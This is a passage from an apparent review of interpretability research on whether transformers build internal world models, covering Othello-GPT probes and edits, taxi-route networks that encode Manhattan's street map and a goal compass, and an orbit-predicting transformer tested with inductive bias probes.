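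This is strong evidence that the network uses the states of individual squares, in the right combinations, to predict moves. It supports exploitation even given Richens and colleagues' warning about circularity, because the predictions fit the edited board specifically. But it is weaker evidence about geometry. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights, neighbouring squares formed a somewhat distorted grid, and a more jumbled grid appeared even for the random network. The edits did not change distances between squares in activation space, so they do not show that those distances matter. The network could store a separate indicator for each of the 64 squares and use its later weights to determine which squares lie on a line.

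A network can contain a readable board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that the board could be read linearly even from a one-layer network, but that only deeper networks used it to make predictions.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the internal board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that this conclusion depended on how the squares were labelled. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate on the same network, whereas linear probes for black and white never exceeded about 75%.

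A short calculation explains how both results can be true. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let b be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × b.

Suppose the activation contains m and b along separate directions. A linear probe can only compute a sum of the form w₁m + w₂b + w₀. A black disc has (m, b) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white disc has (1, −1) or (−1, 1). For each colour, the probe's two outputs average to w₀, so it cannot give high values for every black disc and low values for every white one. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by b and recover the colour.

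The relative code also makes editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activation at each layer. These edits left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues.

The code suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". For example, one pattern that allows a move at D6 is that D5 is "yours" and D4 is "mine". If discs were labelled by colour, the network would need one pattern for black and the opposite one for white. The internal board thus preserves the relations between the discs and the player about to move, and a viewer has to know whose turn it is to recover the colours.

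Someone who knows a domain may therefore not know what to look for inside a network. A person would naturally describe the pieces on the board as black and white, but linear probes for those colors would have missed the network's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues draw a similar lesson about projecting human preconceptions onto a network, although they add that the relative code looks sensible in hindsight.

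Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives another reason to distrust the black-and-white scores. He could predict the board with about 80% accuracy from a record of who placed a disc on each square and when, without calculating any flips. His linear probe for colours was only 74% accurate, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For "mine" and "yours", the record without flips gave 81% accuracy and the linear probe reached 99%, closing more than nine-tenths of the gap between 81% and perfect accuracy.

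Garg also found that the network made more errors after a pass. A player who has no legal move must pass, and the list of moves does not record this. The network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% of those after a pass. Whether the number of moves so far is odd or even normally shows whose turn it is, but a pass breaks that pattern. This may explain the extra errors, though Garg did not test the explanation.

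### How the network computes the board

Whether a square is empty is easy to compute because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. The network only has to check whether that square's token has appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of the first layer. Computing which player owns an occupied square is harder because discs can flip on later moves.

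In an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) propose that the network computes ownership by combining many local rules. They traced one such rule. If the opponent has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the first two layers shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a good guess, since the move at A4 may well have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. It is wrong if B4 or C4 still belongs to the player whose turn it is, but later layers usually correct the error. Lin and colleagues also found that the probes' readings for squares shifted towards one owner and back from layer to layer, as they would if many imperfect rules were adding up.

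There is more evidence for local rules at the next stage, where the network turns its board into legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if a line of one or more "yours" discs runs from that square to a "mine" disc. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 such patterns on the board. They found 610 neurons that each responded to a group of patterns, scoring above 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. In three of the later layers, neurons that each supported a single move covered 75% of the patterns. When they disabled pattern neurons in the layers before the last, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, and the probabilities of other moves hardly changed.

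Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, counting from 0, trees with at most four questions on any path explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons entirely, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

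In a narrower test, they chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They disabled the neurons that responded to the first pattern, then compared positions where only the first pattern made the move legal with positions where only the second did.

| Effect of disabling the neurons for one pattern | Move legal through that pattern | Move legal through the other pattern |
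|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Cases in which the probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Cases in which it fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |

The difference was larger for squares away from the centre. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other mechanisms must also support it.

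The share of rule-based neurons does not measure how much of the board local rules compute. Singh and colleagues place these neurons mainly in the layers that find legal moves, while the earlier layers seem to build the board in a more distributed way. They also cite Jim Maar's work on "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership across many moves and do not fit an account based on separate rules. Lin and colleagues could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules they found. There is good evidence that the network finds legal moves largely through local rules. It plausibly builds the board in the same way, but fewer worked examples support that hypothesis.

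Local rules may also conflict less with a general algorithm than they seem to. One reader of Lin and colleagues' post compared the network to a circuit that adds numbers, in which each component performs a trivial operation and none contains the method of addition. The 1,036 patterns all follow from a single rule about trapping discs. A network that checks them in parallel has applied that general rule many times, even if it learned each application separately.

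### States of the board and changes between them

Freeborn describes Othello as a process that updates the board after each move, together with a constraint on which moves are legal. The editing experiments mostly test the constraint, because they change the network's internal board and measure the effect on its next move. It is less clear whether the network also preserves the update.

If the internal board is correct before and after every move, it changes in step with the game, as matching dynamics requires. The old board, the player and the move together determine the new board, so some function must map them to the next internal board. But the network need not compute that function. As another reader of the post pointed out, a transformer cannot start from its finished board when it processes the next move, because that board is in the upper layers and the lower layers have no access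 to it. By the time an upper layer can access the old board, the new one is already complete. An ordinary program that updates the board move by move may need 60 steps in sequence, and the network has only 8 layers. The network therefore has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves and from partial results at earlier positions.

Some evidence fits this account. Using probes of moderate size, Li and colleagues could read a square's state most accurately when it had been unchanged for some time, and less accurately when it had just changed or had stayed the same for very long. If a program stored the board and updated it, its record of a disc should not become less accurate with age.

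The network does, however, represent some information about change. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move flipped it. When they subtracted this direction for a disc that had just flipped, the network's predictions moved towards those for a board on which the disc had not flipped, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore uses information about which discs have just flipped to predict moves, even though it cannot apply those flips to a stored board.

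Patchwork rules can therefore represent the board's states very accurately, but they match its dynamics only in that each board in the sequence is right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a network that tracks a changing external state, which fairly describes the result. Craik's small-scale model does more, because it can start from a state and predict later ones using a rule that mirrors how the world changes.

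The network also doesn't always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were often legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the full board could be read, and this became more common towards the end. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them are likely to be legal moves, so a simpler rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. Edits to the board still changed the predictions late in the game. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to find a legal move, and its success late in the game depends less on the correspondence than the edits alone would suggest.

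The quality of the internal board depends on the training games. Nonlinear probes were wrong on at least 9.4% of squares in the network trained on championship games, compared with 1.7% in the one trained on random games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on random games passed tests of whether its board was coherent, while one trained on championship games failed them. Experts ignore most legal moves, so their games contain less evidence about which moves are legal. Keyon Vafa and colleagues have tested the separate question of whether a network can transfer its board to new tasks.

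### Seven language models and the same game

Most of these findings concern one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on lists of Othello moves. When trained on the full set of random games, every model had an illegal top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language did not help and often made the models worse when Othello games were scarce. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

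Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' activations using a method borrowed from research on translating between languages without a dictionary. They collected final-layer activations from two models and looked for a linear map W that would turn one set into the other. The unsupervised version of the method uses no information about which activations came from the same point in a game. It first trains W so that a second network cannot distinguish the mapped activations of one model from the real activations of the other. It then repeats two steps several times, pairing the closest activations and adjusting W to bring the pairs closer together. For random games, the average cosine similarity after this matching ranged from 73% to 97%, where 100% means that the matched activations point in the same direction.

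High similarity shows that two models arrange positions in a game in similar ways. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes can provide, but the comparison does not involve the board. Two models could also match because both encode the number of moves or which squares are occupied. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and after that much training on random games their top prediction was illegal between 27% and 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common was not enough for reliable play.

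Yuan and Søgaard also compared the code for the predicted move with the codes for other squares. In the examples they show, the closest match was a neighbouring square. This result bears more directly on the layout of the board, but it comes from a handful of positions. The study is good evidence that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but it adds little to what researchers had already learned from the edits to Othello-GPT about how a network does so.

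Earlier work on chess inspired this research. In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. Its predictions suggested that it was tracking the board, but they did not look for a board inside the model. Adam Karvonen reported finding one in a chess-playing language model in 2024, and Joshi and colleagues studied a model of draughts the same year. A network has to track different things in chess and Othello. A chess move changes at most four squares, whereas an Othello move can flip discs along several lines at once. However, chess pieces move in different ways, and a move is illegal if it exposes the player's own king. Karvonen's model learned from games between people, and he found that it also estimated the players' skill. Skill is not part of the board position and does not affect which moves are legal, but it helps predict which legal move a person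 will choose.

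## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides

A network that gives directions has to learn a city's street connections piece by piece, because no single rule determines them in the way that the rule about trapping discs determines every legal move in Othello. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and concluded that none had recovered the street map, although nearly every turn they predicted was legal. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the activations of one of these networks and found an accurate map. Both findings can be true, because Vafa, Chen and colleagues judged the map by the routes that the networks produced, while Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas judged it by a network's internal states.

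### Learning from lists of directions

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, each with one of eight compass directions. Each training example gives the origin, the destination, the moves, such as "N, NW, E", and a token that ends the ride. The intersections appear only as arbitrary names, so nothing in the input indicates where they are or which are adjacent.

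They trained separate networks on three kinds of ride. The first network learned from the shortest paths between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi trips. For the second, they varied the street lengths at random, as traffic might, which produced several "shortest" paths for the same trip. The third learned from 91 million random walks, each with its end point given as the destination.

All three networks produced valid routes for between 96% and 99% of trips that were not in their training data, and the one trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time. Their top prediction was a legal move in nearly 100% of cases. A linear probe could read the current intersection from each network's last layer with at least 91% accuracy.

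### Tests that look beyond the next move

A high rate of legal moves can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no record of the board.

They therefore define a world model by whole sequences of moves. A network recovers the map if, after any valid start to a ride, the continuations it treats as possible are exactly those a taxi could drive. In practice, they count a continuation as possible if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. This definition applies only to the network's outputs, not to its activations.

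One test, compression, uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The network should treat the same continuations as possible after both. The network trained on random walks passed for 50% of the situations tested, and the other two passed for 10% or less. Another test, distinction, uses routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the network can tell which continuations are valid in one but not the other. The random-walk network found essentially all of these differences, but the shortest-path network found only 20%. That low score is partly to be expected, because a perfect route-finder that only took shortest paths would also reject most of the continuations that a taxi could drive.

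Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They had the network generate routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and traced each one on the real map for as long as its moves were legal. When a route made an illegal move, they added a false street, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue furthest. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added random errors to real routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan. So random errors alone do not explain the network's distorted map.

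The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced the taxi off its route by replacing some of the network's moves with the legal move it rated least likely. For the shortest-path network, replacing 1% of moves reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time with half its moves replaced, but only 51% of the time with three quarters replaced.

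Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between the two versions of Othello-GPT on the compression test. The model trained on random games scored 0.98, while the model trained on championship games scored 0.00.

Some of the random-walk network's trouble came from stopping its training early. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a narrower network on the same walks for six passes through the data, because performance was still improving after the original study's single pass. With random detours on three quarters of moves, 85% of the narrower network's routes were valid, compared with 74% for the original network. The map drawn from the narrower network's routes still contained false streets.

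### Finding the intersections inside the network

In a preprint, Beckmann and colleagues re-examined the original random-walk network, which has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. No one seems to have independently replicated their findings about the activations or published a challenge to them. Teoh and colleagues repeated only tests of behaviour, and did so before the preprint appeared.

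To find the network's code for an intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged its activations over many visits to that intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. They then identified the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections, on rides they had not used to calculate the averages.

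They tested whether the network uses these codes with an edit that they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is at X, just north of its destination, so that the correct move is south. Another intersection, T, is just west of the destination, and the correct move from there is east. With u for the code of an intersection, they changed the activation h at layer 11 to

h′ = h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X).

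If the network uses the code to choose its moves, it should now send the taxi east. In 200 such scenes, it made the move that was correct from T 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used the codes of random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half of the available scenes for 94.0% of the testable intersections.

This is the same test as swapping the codes for two corners of the city block. It shows that the network combines its position with its destination to choose a move. But every scene was one move from the destination, so a list of the links into each destination would be enough to answer correctly. The edit therefore does not show that the network uses the layout of the streets over longer distances.

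### Where the streets lead

A map also needs connections between its intersections. The codes contain the legal moves. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the network's final output step to each intersection's average activation at layer 31, the moves given a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones at 99.4% of intersections. But a list of legal moves does not specify where each one leads, so they ran two further tests.

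In the steering test, the researchers inserted the code for an intersection into a short artificial ride, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's code grew most in the next activation. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 links and in the top five for 93.3%. This is close to a direct test of matching dynamics because it compares the network's update with the code for the intersection the move leads to.

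In the probing test, the researchers trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict the code of the intersection a move would reach. At intersections left out of the training, the probes identified the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time, including for moves the taxi did not go on to make. When the researchers shuffled the targets, accuracy fell to 0.03%. This result shows only that the information is available, whereas in the steering test the network itself produces the next position.

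The two tests give conflicting results for other networks. On the narrower network from Teoh and colleagues, the probes were 81.9% accurate, but the steering test placed the correct intersection in the top five for only 39.7% of links. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the artificial ride, which supplies just one earlier position, does not suit how that network tracks its position. They treat success in the steering test as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a network encodes the streets. That is reasonable, but it leaves the evidence for matching dynamics strongest in one network.

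### Keeping track of position

The network seems to keep a running estimate of its position, although it could in principle calculate the position from the origin and the full list of moves. It updates the estimate from the positions encoded at earlier points in the ride, which Beckmann and colleagues call a look-back window.

They found it by deleting position information from the earlier activations and then trying to read the current position. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Leaving the most recent earlier position intact raised accuracy to 60.0%, and leaving the last six raised it to 91.7%. Deleting information about every move except the latest lowered accuracy only to 99.0%. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to reconstruct much of its board from the list of moves.

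### The goal compass

To reach a destination, the network must do more than track position and make legal moves. It also relies on a circular code for the direction from the taxi to its goal, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. Researchers have found circular codes in language models too.

To locate the compass, they sorted activations into 16 groups by the bearing of the goal and averaged each group, after removing most of what depended on the particular intersection. If μ(b) is the average for group b and θ(b) is its bearing, the compass has two axes:

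v₁ = Σ cos θ(b) μ(b) and v₂ = Σ sin θ(b) μ(b).

An activation's position along these axes gives an angle, much as two coordinates give a point's direction from the centre of a circle. At layer 16, this angle differed from the true bearing of the goal by a median of 18.1° on new rides.

When they set the compass to a chosen direction and let the network drive for 12 moves, the taxi's overall direction of travel differed from it by a median of 18.1°. When they deleted the compass, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the taxi often failed to arrive. On trips that started 18 to 32 moves from the goal, its success rate fell from 94% to 23%. Deleting two random directions had almost no effect.

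They also found a direction in activation space that controls how much the taxi wanders. The network learned from random walks, and its successful routes were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. Pushing activations along this direction reduced that to 1.26 times, although slightly fewer rides ended at the goal. The network thus already had most of what it needed to take direct routes, even though its training had never rewarded them.

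A driver with a compass and a list of legal moves can cross much of a city without planning a route by picking, at each intersection, the legal move that points most directly towards the goal. This resembles the place cells in Ormond and O'Keefe's honeycomb maze, whose preferred directions converged on the goal. When Beckmann and colleagues compared the two mechanisms, the compass accounted for nearly all of the preference for legal moves towards the goal over those away from it. The connections between intersections may therefore serve mainly to update the taxi's position. No experiment has shown the network searching those connections for a route.

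### What the internal map preserves

The codes for the intersections are arranged in an orderly way, but not as a scale model of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups, with the same legal moves within each group. For 91% of intersections, the code was closer in direction to its own group's average than to any other group's. When an algorithm clustered the codes, the clusters agreed much better with the groups of legal moves (0.574) than with location on the map (0.192), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

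Nearness on the map has a weaker effect on how similar the codes are. Among pairs of intersections with the same legal moves, the nearest fifth had codes with an average cosine similarity of 0.290, compared with 0.213 for the farthest fifth. Two intersections at opposite ends of the island can therefore have more similar codes than two adjacent ones.

A linear probe could nevertheless recover the city's layout from the codes at layer 6. It predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of its training, explaining 98.8% of the variation in each, compared with about half for a network with random weights. Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the network uses these coordinates. The network must somehow obtain the bearing of the goal, and it might do so by subtracting one set of coordinates from another, like the imagined network with the two-number code for the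 city block. Showing this would require changing an intersection's coordinates in the codes and checking whether the compass turned to match.

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network meets two philosophical conditions for representing its world, structural isomorphism and exploitation. The evidence is good for two kinds of relations, which moves are legal at an intersection and which intersection each move leads to, though the match is approximate. It does not extend to distances between intersections. The arrangement of intersections in activation space only faintly resembles their arrangement in Manhattan, so someone who expected neighbouring intersections to be side by side there might have concluded that the network had no map.

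The network keeps the codes for the intersections in a group close together but distinct, rather than merging the intersections as a homomorphism might. Merging them would cause errors later in a ride, because the same move from two intersections in a group can lead to places with different legal moves.

### How overlapping codes cause illegal moves

The network has codes for 4,516 intersections, but 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among them. The codes therefore have to overlap, which is called superposition. When the network activates the code for the taxi's true intersection, it also partly activates many others.

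A short calculation shows when this leads to an error. Scale every code to length 1, and let w be the strength of the activation along the code for the true intersection. A wrong intersection whose code has cosine similarity c to the true one gets a score of wc + ε, where ε is whatever the rest of the activation contributes. The wrong intersection overtakes the true one when

ε > w(1 − c).

If w is 360, a wrong intersection with a similarity of 0.65 overtakes the true one when ε exceeds 126, but one with a similarity of 0.38 does so only when ε exceeds 223. If w falls to 244, the second threshold drops to 151. So when the position signal is weaker, the same amount of noise can make less similar intersections rank above the true one.

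These figures are close to what Beckmann and colleagues measured. In mild errors, the median strength was 360 and the median similarity was 0.65. Because intersections with similar codes tend to have the same legal moves, the network usually made a move that was also legal at the true intersection. It could then recover its position from the look-back window. In more serious errors, the median strength was 244 and the median similarity was 0.38, and the two intersections typically shared only a third of their legal moves.

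Grouping the codes by legal moves therefore keeps many errors from making the next move illegal. Arranging them by location would offer less protection. On a grid of one-way streets, one intersection along an avenue may allow a turn east and the next a turn west, so confusing them could easily produce an illegal move.

The serious errors are concentrated in situations that rarely occur in training. Beckmann and colleagues generated new rides between the kinds of origin and destination that Vafa and colleagues had used to draw their map. The median distance from origin to destination was 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. The network reached its goal on 81% of these rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. More than half of the illegal moves came when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such moments made up 5.4% of these rides, but only 0.1% of rides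 like those in training. The position signal weakens sharply at these moments. Moving only the destination farther away weakened the signal in 87% of cases, and nobody has explained why.

They sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the activations just before each move. The last column gives the share of the illegal-move probability that disappeared when they removed the noise from the position code.

| Type of failure | Share of illegal moves | State of the position code | Effect of removing noise |
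|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection scores highest and shares few legal moves with the true one | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection scores highest, but wrong ones still promote an illegal move | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The signal is so weak that an almost unrelated intersection scores highest | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop the ride appears far from the goal, along with unusually strong noise | 74% |

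Most of the remaining cases occurred because the network chose its moves at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigned them, and occasionally picked a very unlikely one.

The experiments support the view that the position signal influences the network's moves and isn't merely correlated with them. Weakening the signal and adding noise made the network produce illegal moves from states it had previously handled correctly. When the researchers instead pushed activations towards the code for a particular wrong intersection, the network's illegal moves were always ones that would have been legal there, so it was applying correct information about the streets to the wrong place.

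### How much better localisation repairs

This account also changes how to interpret the earlier tests. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network's position was correct at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures occurred during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score on this network therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to finish a long ride, rather than a failure to register that two routes have met.

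The detour test has a similar explanation. A single forced move disturbed the position code no more than a move the network chose. But repeated forced moves took the taxi away from its goal, along routes that were very unlikely in training, until the position signal weakened.

As a final check, they added the code for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Original network | With position reinforced |
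|---|---|---|
| Long rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reached the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit prevented about two thirds of the illegal rides in the first test, so poor tracking of position was probably their main cause. It prevented only about a quarter of the failures in the detour test and a third of those in the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the poor results on all three tests to localisation. They may be right, since a single edit of fixed strength might not fully repair the position code, but the results are also consistent with other causes.

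One network can also track its position better than another without having a better map. The narrower random-walk network from Teoh and colleagues did no better than the large one on most measures of its map, and its codes worked in the teleportation test for fewer intersections (88.5% against 94.0%). But it confused its position about a third as often, and it reached the goal on 77.5% of detour rides. Its longer training may partly explain these results. A version that also learned to predict its own next activation performed slightly better.

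### Acting well with a poor map

The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest paths look very different inside. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three original networks.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation worked in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
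| Next intersection found by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Long rides without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Detour rides that reached the goal | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Both shortest-path networks have a compass that guides their moves, but little of the map that the random-walk network contains. Size and amount of training are unlikely to explain the difference, because the network trained on noisy shortest paths is as large as the random-walk network and processed nearly twice as much text, counting repeated passes.

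Their maps may be better than these figures suggest, because the measurements depend on how the codes are read. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe read the current position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. Yet the probe's directions worked less well than the averages when used to change the position in the teleportation test. The network contains information about its current position, but no one has found a form of it that reliably controls the network's moves.

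The shortest-path network was nonetheless very reliable on ordinary trips, with 99% of its routes valid. It did not need a map like the random-walk network's to achieve that. But it lacked the ability to continue from places where a shortest path would not have taken it, and detours on 1% of moves made a third of its routes invalid.

A network trained on random walks passes through a similar stage. Beckmann and colleagues trained a new copy of the narrower network and measured it during training. After 1,500 of 300,000 steps, it had the exact set of legal moves for 87% of intersections and a compass with an error of about 25°, but they could read only 8.8% of intersections reliably, and it reached the goal on 4% of detour rides. By the end of training, they could read 99.6% of intersections reliably, and it reached the goal on 77% of detour rides. In this one run, the network first grouped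 intersections by their legal moves and later learned to tell the members of each group apart. Most of its ability to cope with detours came with that second step.

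## A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton described the forces that produce them. Both descriptions are correct, and a network that accurately predicts a planet's next position might rely on either or neither. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not apply Newton's mechanics on new tasks. Two papers from 2026 offer different explanations for this result.

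### Ellipses and forces

According to Kepler's laws, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) notes that these laws replaced a thick book of coordinates with a few numbers for each planet. These include the semi-major axis (half the ellipse's longest diameter) and the eccentricity (how far the ellipse departs from a circle). Freeborn describes a Keplerian model as such numbers together with rules for deriving the planet's position from them.

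Newton's account starts from the planet's state, meaning its position and velocity, and from the masses of the two bodies. The star pulls the planet with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force changes the velocity, the velocity changes the position, and repeating this calculation traces the orbit.

Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, in units that make its speed and its acceleration towards the star both equal to 1. The star is at (0, 0), and the planet is at (1, 0) and moving in the direction (0, 1). On Kepler's account, the planet follows the circle through an angle of 0.1 radians in 0.1 units of time, which takes it to

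(cos 0.1, sin 0.1) ≈ (0.995, 0.100).

On Newton's account, the planet continues in a straight line while the star pulls it slightly inwards, so its new position is about

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + ½ × 0.1² × (−1, 0) = (0.995, 0.100).

The predictions agree to three decimal places. But if the star's mass suddenly doubles, so does the acceleration, and Newton's calculation gives (0.990, 0.100). Further steps trace an ellipse that brings the planet within a third of its original distance from the star. The circle fitted to the earlier positions still gives (0.995, 0.100). Someone using Kepler's laws could fit a new ellipse, but only after observing part of the new orbit. If a second star joined the system, the planet's path would generally not be an ellipse at all, but Newton's calculation would still work once the second star's force was added.

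Kepler's description preserves the shape and timing of a whole path, and Newton's preserves how each state leads to the next. Both are real relations in the domain, so a network without Newton's law might still contain a structure that resembles its domain.

### The inductive bias probe

The "inductive bias probe" of Vafa and colleagues differs from a linear probe in that it retrains the whole network on small new tasks and measures how it extrapolates. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when many fit its data. A few examples never determine the answers for other inputs, so the network's answers to those inputs are evidence of which inputs it treats as alike.

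Here a world model, in the weaker sense of the term, is a mapping φ from each input x to a state. A task is consistent with the world model if the correct answer y depends only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g.

In the simplest case, a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. To create a new task, the researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to each position. They fine-tune the network on 100 example sequences, meaning that they continue its training on them, and then collect its predictions m(x) for other sequences. After 100 such tasks, they calculate two scores:

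- Respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′).
- Distinguishing state: 1 minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that always output 1 would score perfectly on respecting state without distinguishing any states.

Orbits have continuous states, so the researchers measure the distance between the network's predictions for two inputs, averaged over many tasks. They compare these distances with those from an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the network extrapolates from the state, its predictions should be close together for the same pairs of inputs as the oracle's are.

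### Accurate orbits and inaccurate forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each training sequence listed the bodies' coordinates at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, gave each bin its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

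The researchers then created 100 new tasks whose answers were weighted sums of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. An oracle given the true states did well by averaging the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states. It used no law of gravity, so a system could pass the test just by generalising from similar states.

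Finally, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of further systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. Five random samples of predictions gave five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which does not even include the distance between the bodies. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

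Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses different rules of thumb for different slices of data. The formulas found by symbolic regression are weak evidence about what those rules are, because the method returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple pattern, and the formula is then likely to vary from sample to sample. A safer conclusion is that no single simple law fits the network's predictions.

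The oracle also had an advantage over the network because it received the planet's mass directly. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the network could hardly infer that mass from the positions, since it barely affects the planet's path around a much heavier star. The researchers reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. This network also did poorly, although the formula for its predictions, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, gave a force that weakens with distance.

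### Grouping states by their next moves

Vafa and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they tested five network architectures on the line of positions and on Othello. The transformer's top prediction in Othello was almost always a legal move, but it scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing it.

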